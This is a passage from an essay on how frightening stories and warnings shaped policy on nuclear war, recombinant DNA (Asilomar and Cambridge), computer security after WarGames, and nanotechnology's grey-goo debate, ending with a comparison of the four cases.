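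David Craig, a television producer and academic, makes a much larger claim for the film, which he says in his book's subtitle "Helped End the Cold War" (GBH, *Forty Years After The Day After*, 2023). Reagan did become more conciliatory in 1984, and in 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that abolished a whole class of missiles. But on 18 November 1983 he also recorded a "most sobering" briefing on the military's plans for a nuclear war, and wrote that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that Americans ought to reassure them. Earlier that month, the Soviet military had nearly mistaken a NATO exercise for a real attack.

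Any of these could have influenced the president, and Overpeck finds that the film had no immediately noticeable effect on his foreign policy. For example, the president went ahead with new missiles in Europe. The diaries are good evidence that the film depressed him, but they don't show that it changed any of his decisions.

### The Asilomar conference

Biologists began to worry about genetic engineering before anything had gone wrong. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned him to object, and Berg postponed the experiment.

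The biologists worried that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory, infect people and perhaps spread cancer. Journalists compared this to Michael Crichton's 1969 novel *The Andromeda Strain*, about a deadly microbe from space. The biologists could name the virus, the bacterium and the way it might reach people, so their worry did not depend on fiction.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on the experiments that seemed most dangerous. The following February about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, with some journalists and a few lawyers. Several scientists disliked having any rules. The lawyers then explained how much a university might have to pay if its work made someone ill, which helped make attendees more open to them.

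The conference agreed to end the pause and match the precautions to the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories, and many would also need weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued detailed rules based on this plan. For one class of weakened bacteria, the rules required that no more than one in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory. The rules banned some experiments but did not bind private companies.

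### Frankenstein in Cambridge

On the day the NIH rules came out, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard University's planned laboratory for moderately risky experiments. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had warned that scientists might produce an incurable disease or even a monster, and had asked whether this was Dr Frankenstein's dream. At the hearing he told the scientists to avoid jargon and pressed them to guarantee that nothing could go wrong. George Wald, a Nobel laureate at Harvard, opposed the laboratory, while his colleague Mark Ptashne said the dangers were purely hypothetical.

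The next year, Vellucci asked the National Academy of Sciences to find out whether two creatures reported in a newspaper, one with orange eyes and the other hairy and nine feet tall, had anything to do with genetic engineering. The request can make him seem overly influenced by horror films, but he may not have been entirely serious.

Despite the talk of monsters, the Cambridge city council eventually allowed the research, with stricter safeguards than the NIH required. It first asked for a three-month pause, later extended, and appointed a board of eight residents, including a nurse, an engineer and a man who sold heating oil. The board questioned scientists on both sides for months before recommending this approach, which the council made law in February 1977. The law covered private companies as well as universities and set up a city committee to oversee the work. Biotechnology companies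 later moved to Cambridge in large numbers, partly because they knew what the rules would be.

References to Frankenstein helped draw attention to the hearings, but the residents who studied the evidence reached a conclusion that had little to do with the story. They also asked whether people who lived near a laboratory were willing to accept the risk, a question the scientists at Asilomar had mostly decided for themselves.

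### What the Asilomar scientists left out

Nobody has traced an epidemic to the experiments that worried Berg and his colleagues. Admirers of Asilomar say early caution worked, in that scientists paused the experiments, wrote rules, kept the public's trust and relaxed the rules as they learned more. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 but passed none. By 1982, diabetics could use human insulin made by altered bacteria.

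When a feared disaster doesn't happen, it is hard to tell whether precautions prevented it or there was nothing to prevent. Experiments helped settle this question for genetic engineering. In the late 1970s, NIH scientists put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria in a high-security laboratory. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. Pathogens do escape from laboratories. In 1978, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox that probably came from a university laboratory in her building. But that was a natural virus. The particular danger that had started the debate now looked much smaller, and the NIH gradually loosened its rules.

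In a 2015 essay on gene editing, Jasanoff and two colleagues argued that the scientists at Asilomar had asked too narrow a question, reducing the problem to laboratory safety. The organisers had set aside biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans at the start. The conference also gave little attention to who would own altered organisms, or what would happen when companies deliberately released them. People later fought over these questions in court cases about patents and field trials, and in Europe's long dispute over genetically modified food. Jasanoff and her colleagues saw that dispute as the public reopening subjects the scientists had closed.

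Berg replied that the pressing question in 1975 was whether the experiments could make people ill, and that the meeting had no time for everything else. This is a fair point, since a conference that tried to settle patents, weapons and the future of human heredity in four days might have settled nothing. But the narrow agenda also suited the biologists who chose it. They knew more than anyone about bacteria in laboratories, but would have had to share authority on ownership or weapons. Senator Edward Kennedy complained a few months later that scientists were making public policy in private.

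At least one of the omitted dangers was real. In the 1970s and 1980s the Soviet Union ran a secret programme that used genetic engineering to develop weapons, including germs that resisted antibiotics. A longer discussion at Asilomar would hardly have stopped it. But the scientists there feared an accident, so they wrote rules for careful people working in laboratories, and those rules could do nothing about a government that wanted to cause harm. AI laws could have similar gaps. A law written to stop a machine from escaping might do little about an official who uses an obedient machine to watch or silence people, or vice versa.

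## Computer security and nanotechnology

Four months before President Reagan watched *The Day After* at Camp David, he watched another film about nuclear war there, *WarGames*, which opened on 3 June 1983. Its teenage hero uses his home computer to dial every telephone number in a Californian town, looking for a company whose new games he wants to play. He reaches a military computer instead, guesses the password, "Joshua", and starts what he thinks is a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The computer, which controls America's missiles, treats the game as a real war and nearly launches them.

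### Reagan's question

The War Zone's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously* dates the Camp David screening to 4 June. On 8 June, according to MEL Magazine, Reagan asked a roomful of cabinet members and congressmen whether anyone had seen the film. Nobody had, so he told them the plot. Fred Kaplan (2016) reports that Reagan then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think."

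In Kaplan's account, the question set off a series of memos and studies that ended fifteen months later in National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145). Now I Know's *How Matthew Broderick Helped Shape American Computer Law* repeats Democratic congressman Vic Fazio's recollection that Reagan raised the film at a White House meeting about arms reduction. Reagan admitted that he didn't understand computers very well, but said of the boy in the film, "He had tied into NORAD!" (NORAD is the command that watches for attacks on North America.) Fazio's recollection confirms that the film was on Reagan's mind, but not that it led to the directive.

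Reagan signed NSDD-145, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), on 17 September 1984. The directive describes government systems as "highly susceptible to interception, unauthorized electronic access, and related forms of technical exploitation", and says that foreign nations already use such methods extensively and that terrorists and criminals could use them too. It does not mention the film or teenagers.

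The directive also replaced PD-24, President Carter's policy on protecting telecommunications, which the National Security Agency's *NACSI No. 6002* dates to 16 November 1977. Reagan told agencies to continue the work they had begun under PD-24. The main change was to treat computers and telecommunications as one problem and put the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, in charge of the standards for both.

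The CIA's archive holds a twelve-page draft, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), which its catalogue dates to 1 September 1983. If that date is right, officials had a draft within three months of Reagan's question. They may have hurried because the president was interested, or already had most of it ready. A draft from before June 1983 would show that the work began before he asked. On present evidence, the film probably made the subject more urgent, while the content came from worries the NSA already had.

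The directive then caused a dispute unrelated to the film. It covered government information that was sensitive but not secret, and in October 1986 the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986) set out how agencies should protect it. Members of Congress and companies that sold access to databases objected to letting a military intelligence agency influence who could see unclassified information. The administration withdrew the policy in 1987, and Congress passed a law giving the civilian National Bureau of Standards responsibility for most unclassified federal systems. The dispute was over which office should control information, the kind of risk that Farrell and Shalizi emphasise.

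### A weakness that specialists knew about

According to Kaplan, the screenwriters checked their plot by calling Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked closely with the military. Ware had been warning about the security of shared computers since 1967. He told them that a military computer might well be accessible to outsiders, because officers who wanted to work from home left connections open. So when Reagan asked his generals whether the plot was plausible, he was asking about a danger the film had drawn partly from the defence world.

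Congress had also been looking into computer security. The Congressional Research Service finished a 241-page study in February 1983, four months before *WarGames* opened. That autumn the House Subcommittee on Transportation, Aviation and Materials held three days of hearings, which it summarised in *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984). The subcommittee watched a clip from the film and heard from Ware and from Neal Patrick, a 17-year-old member of the 414s, a group of young hackers from Wisconsin.

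The 414s had got into a computer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. They created an account so they could return, and named it "Joshua" after the password in the film. Patrick later told a congressman that he had first questioned the ethics of all this once the FBI knocked at his door.

They had needed very little skill. The manufacturer had printed a standard password in its manual, and nobody at Los Alamos had changed it. Suppose a hacker must instead guess a password of six random letters, and can try one a second:

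26⁶ = 308,915,776 seconds ≈ 9.8 years to try them all

Someone with the manual can break in on the first try. Patrick told the subcommittee that common sense would stop most break-ins without "million-dollar security measures", and Ware said that a computer should disconnect anyone who failed to log in three or five times.

The film was therefore right about a real weakness but exaggerated what an intruder could do, since missile crews in 1983 still had to turn keys to launch. The film also drew attention to the wrong people. Donn Parker, who had collected about 1,100 cases of computer crime at the research institute SRI, said there were no valid statistics on the size of the problem. But Ware told the subcommittee that most of the criminals in Parker's files had been authorised to use the computers they abused. The subcommittee agreed, writing that despite the attention to hackers, "the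 greatest threat to computerized resources remains personnel who are authorized to access them."

Officials mostly overlooked another warning in *WarGames*, about handing decisions to machines. Early in the film, many missile officers fail to turn their keys in a drill, so the military gives their job to a computer. The boy's break-in would have been harmless if people had still been deciding whether to launch. Reagan's directive dealt with intruders and eavesdroppers but did not address how much authority to give a machine.

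### The first computer-crime law

Congress was considering computer-crime bills before *WarGames* came out, although the popular account is that America's main law against hacking began when the president saw the film and got scared (Pressman, 2020, *Game over for the ‘Wargames’ hacking law*). Senator Abraham Ribicoff introduced a bill in 1977, and the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984) records a hearing on a later version in September 1982, nine months before the film. By the end of 1983, members of the House had introduced six more bills on the subject, according to *Attacks on computers*, a summary from Los Alamos.

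Reagan's administration was not pushing especially hard for a new law. An FBI official testified in October 1983 that a computer was an instrument of traditional crimes such as theft, "much like a gun, a knife, or a forger's pen". The president's lawyer, Fielding, had cleared the testimony without objection in *Testimony of Floyd Clarke on Computer Crime* (1983). If Reagan had been demanding a new law because of the film, his lawyer would probably have asked for stronger testimony.

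The committee's report on the bill that passed did include a statement about the film. Telenet, a company whose network many hackers used, called *WarGames* "a realistic representation of the automatic dialing and access capabilities of the personal computer". The committee also warned of hackers who could "trespass into both private and public computer systems", as quoted in *Counterfeit Access Device and Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984*. The U.S. Congress' *Comprehensive Crime Control Act of 1984* (1984) chronology dates both the report and the House's vote to 24 July 1984. Reagan signed the law that October as a chapter of a much larger crime act.

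Legislators used the film to explain a problem they were already trying to solve. The film may have brought them votes, but real break-ins were at least as useful. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986* (1986), a report on the next version of the law, cited the 414s' intrusion at the Sloan-Kettering cancer centre in New York, where they had gained access to the radiation records of 6,000 patients.

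The law later became notorious for its breadth, which owes little to the film. The 1984 version covered only three kinds of conduct: accessing national-security secrets, accessing financial or credit records, and interfering with government computers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law*, only 8% of American households had a computer that year. Congress added offences such as fraud and trafficking in passwords in 1986, and let victims sue in 1994. In 1996 it extended the law to computers used in interstate commerce or communication, which now means almost anything connected to the internet. The Senate Judiciary Committee argued for the 1996 changes as a way to close gaps in the protection of data and networks.

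Prosecutors also made the law harsher in practice. CNET's *From ‘WarGames’ To Aaron Swartz* (2013) quotes the lawyer Jennifer Granick, who blamed the law's extraordinary potential sentences on pressure from the Justice Department. Prosecutors charged Swartz, a programmer, after he downloaded a large number of academic articles. He killed himself in 2013 before his trial.

The film might have had a subtler influence by making people think of hacking as burglary. The law punishes access "without authorization", and EFF's *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025) criticises it for not explaining what that means. The phrase is easy to apply to a boy who dials into NORAD, but hard to apply to a policeman in Georgia who was allowed to use a database of number plates and looked one up for money. The Supreme Court decided only in 2021 that he had not broken this law. But the legal idea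 of unauthorised access came before the screenplay, since Ribicoff's bill had used it in 1977.

### Assemblers and grey goo

In nanotechnology, an engineer told the frightening story first, and novelists took it up later. Eric Drexler's nonfiction book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that would build things by putting atoms where their designers wanted them. One assembler would take far too long to make anything big enough to see, so Drexler proposed that assemblers first build more assemblers.

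He imagined one that could copy itself in 1,000 seconds. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, enough time for 36 doublings:

2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion assemblers

By Drexler's figures, the replicators would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if they hadn't run out of chemicals long before. A replicator that could live on ordinary plants and soil would not run out so soon. It might spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. Drexler called this the "gray goo problem" and concluded that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers."

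Szilard's chain reaction and Good's intelligence explosion have the same structure, and in both, growth continues only until something runs short. In 2000, Robert Freitas, a researcher sympathetic to Drexler, worked out one such limit for nanotechnological replicators. Replicators that took living things apart would release heat, and would release it faster the faster they worked. A swarm slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need around 20 months to finish. That might give people time to notice and respond, though it is not very reassuring.

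Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought the idea to a wider public in April 2000. His *Wired* article, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", is the older warning that Field later gave to AI experts in a survey. Joy had begun to worry after a conversation with the forecaster Ray Kurzweil. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than nuclear weapons in that they might copy themselves, and a small group with the right knowledge might be able to use them. A bomb explodes only once, and building it takes rare materials and a large organisation. Joy proposed "relinquishment", or giving up some kinds of research altogether.

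In Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), a company in the Nevada desert loses control of a swarm of tiny machines that reproduce, learn and hunt people. Crichton quoted Drexler at the front of the book and added an essay presenting the danger as real. In a review, the physicist Freeman Dyson pointed out that air is so thick and sticky for something that small that a nanorobot could fly no faster than about a tenth of an inch a second, which is too slow to chase a person. His objection rules out the chase scenes, but it doesn't rule out machines that copy themselves.

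Chemists disputed that too. Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat to fit where they were needed and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and that living cells already contain molecular machines that build proteins. Cells show that molecules can build copies of themselves, but not that engineers could build a faster, tougher version able to eat nearly anything.

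Smalley, whose company made carbon nanotubes, told Drexler in 2003 that "you and people around you have scared our children." Neither Smalley's commercial interest nor Drexler's love of big ideas is a reason to reject either man's chemistry.

### Superhuman AI in a law of 2003

President Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act on 3 December 2003. It authorised about $3.7 billion for research over four years. It also required officials to consider ethical, legal, environmental and other social concerns as the technology developed, including the possible use of nanotechnology in "developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity".

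American law therefore mentioned superhuman AI almost twenty years before President Biden's executive order. The wording probably came from forecasters, since Kurzweil and Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute had testified to the House Science Committee that April. Mark Gubrud had coined the term AGI for one of the institute's conferences six years earlier.

The act also ordered a study of self-replicating machines, their release into the environment, and the use of nanotechnology to develop AI. Drexler's supporters had wanted a study of whether his kind of manufacturing was feasible, but the final text instead required one on "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules join up by themselves, as they do when soap forms a bubble. Chemists already knew that this worked. The National Research Council looked at Drexler's proposals anyway, and concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet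 reliably predict how well such manufacturing would perform.

Mentioning superhuman AI in a statute achieved very little, because a sociotechnical imaginary needs an institution to sustain it and this one had only a clause. The clause required officials to consider the subject but set no deadline and didn't require any agency to report on it annually. The wider instruction had some result, since the National Science Foundation funded two university centres to study nanotechnology's effects on society. But no rules about AI came of it, and when companies began training large language models, regulators had to start more or less from nothing.

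### From grey goo to toxic particles

British newspapers reported in April 2003 that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo. He later wrote that he had never used the expression. Campaigners at the ETC Group had called for a moratorium on making new nanomaterials, mainly because little was known about their safety. In June the government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, Britain's leading bodies for science and engineering, to investigate.

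Their July 2004 report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, discussed grey goo in an annex. The academies had found no evidence in the scientific literature that such self-replicating machines were possible, and no sign that mainstream scientists or companies were trying to make them. Drexler had also changed his emphasis. In a paper published that June, he and Chris Phoenix argued that a fixed factory would be easier to build than a free-living replicator and just as useful, so nobody would have a good reason to make the dangerous kind. They thought someone could still make one deliberately, and took that possibility more seriously than an accident.

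The academies were more concerned about particles that companies were already putting in sunscreens and other products. A cube of material one centimetre wide has a surface of 6 square centimetres. If it is cut into cubes 100 nanometres wide (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre), the total surface is 60 square metres. Chemical reactions happen at surfaces, so a substance that is harmless in lumps may be harmful as a fine powder. Very small particles can also reach parts of the body that larger ones can't, and long carbon nanotubes are shaped like asbestos fibres.

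That last worry gained some support in 2008, when Craig Poland and colleagues injected long nanotubes into the abdomens of mice and found inflammation and scarring like those that asbestos causes. Short or tangled nanotubes had much less effect. Injecting fibres into mice is different from workers inhaling them, but the result gave employers a good reason to keep the fibres out of factory air.

The academies recommended that regulators treat a chemical in nanoparticle form as a new substance, that laboratories and factories handle such particles as if they were hazardous, and that an independent committee check them before companies used them in cosmetics. They also asked for a research centre to study toxicity. The British government declined to fund the centre, and regulation took years:

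- From 2013, EU law required cosmetics companies to print "nano" after such ingredients on the label and to notify regulators before selling most products containing them. France began a compulsory register of nanomaterials the same year.
- In 2017 the US Environmental Protection Agency required companies to report existing information on the nanomaterials they made.
- From 2020, companies had to give European regulators specific data on the nanoparticle forms of their chemicals, much as the academies had proposed sixteen years earlier.

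The order of events suggests that grey goo did not simply distract people from toxicity. In April 2003, at the same congressional hearing where Kurzweil spoke about self-replication, Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University, testified that scientists knew very little about the toxicity of engineered nanomaterials. In Britain, publicity about grey goo helped to create the pressure for an inquiry, which dismissed grey goo and took up toxicity. The delay in dealing with toxicity came later, when grey goo no longer competed with it for attention but work on it still needed funding that other work also sought.

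### Four technologies compared

| Technology | Accuracy of the story | Route into policy | What it brought to attention | What it hid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | Wells was right that atomic bombs were possible, wrong about how they would explode | Szilard read the novel and kept his patent secret | What a chain reaction could do in a war | Little that anyone has traced to the novel; officials' later picture of containment left out residents' dread |
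| Genetic engineering | Poor: no epidemic or monster came from the experiments | Scientists raised the alarm themselves; a mayor used *Frankenstein* at public hearings | Whether a laboratory's neighbours accepted the risk | Weapons and ownership, though the scientists' agenda did more to hide these than any novel |
| Computer security | Good on passwords and telephone lines, poor on missiles | A president's question, then a clip and a quotation in Congress | Careless security in important systems | Dishonest insiders, and the danger of giving a computer control of weapons |
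| Nanotechnology | Poor so far: nobody has built a free-living replicator | A popular science book, a magazine article and testimony to Congress | A new industry that few officials had examined | Toxic particles, at least in the headlines |

The two accurate stories were close to what specialists already knew. Wells had read Soddy, and the makers of *WarGames* had called Ware. People could also check each story's main claim soon after it mattered. Vessey took a week to check the claim in *WarGames*, and once physicists knew that uranium could split, Szilard and Zinn checked Wells's in an afternoon. Nobody could check the claim about grey goo this way, because the machine did not exist and chemists disagreed about whether it could. A story's distance from working engineers seems to predict its accuracy better than how much it sounds like fiction, although four cases are too few to establish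 this.

Across the four cases, stories seem to have influenced whether officials looked at a technology more than what they decided once specialists and interested parties had joined in. Officials did not simply enact the plot in any of them. Reagan's directive was about foreign spies, the Cambridge council asked about its residents' consent, and the British academies wrote about sunscreen. Szilard, who acted on the novel's warning himself, is the clearest exception to this pattern.

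Four cases chosen for their stories can't show how often fictional warnings come true, and neither can Szilard's case alone. Suppose 20 of 100 new technologies inspire famous stories of disaster, and 5 of those 20 prove very dangerous. If 20 of the other 80 also prove very dangerous, the rate is 25% in both groups, so technologies with famous stories are no more likely to be dangerous than the rest. A researcher who studies only four technologies from the first group can't discover this. A fair study would choose technologies before looking for stories about them, and would include some that had no famous novel, such as the refrigerator gases that damaged the ozone layer. Governments agreed to limit those gases in 1987, two years after British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica, so governments can act quickly on a danger without a famous story about it.

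The four cases also overlap. Novels by Crichton figure in two of them, and people who debated genetic engineering and nanotechnology had the atomic bomb in mind. How accurate a prediction seems also depends on when someone judges it. In 1932 Wells's atomic bombs would have seemed a failed prediction, and grey goo could in principle still prove possible.

Nobody can know how computer security policy would have developed without *WarGames*. By 1983, Carter's directive was six years old, the 414s were breaking into computers, and Congress already had a computer-crime bill, so much the same policies might have arrived a year or two later. But officials might also have kept ignoring Ware, as they had for most of the previous fifteen years.
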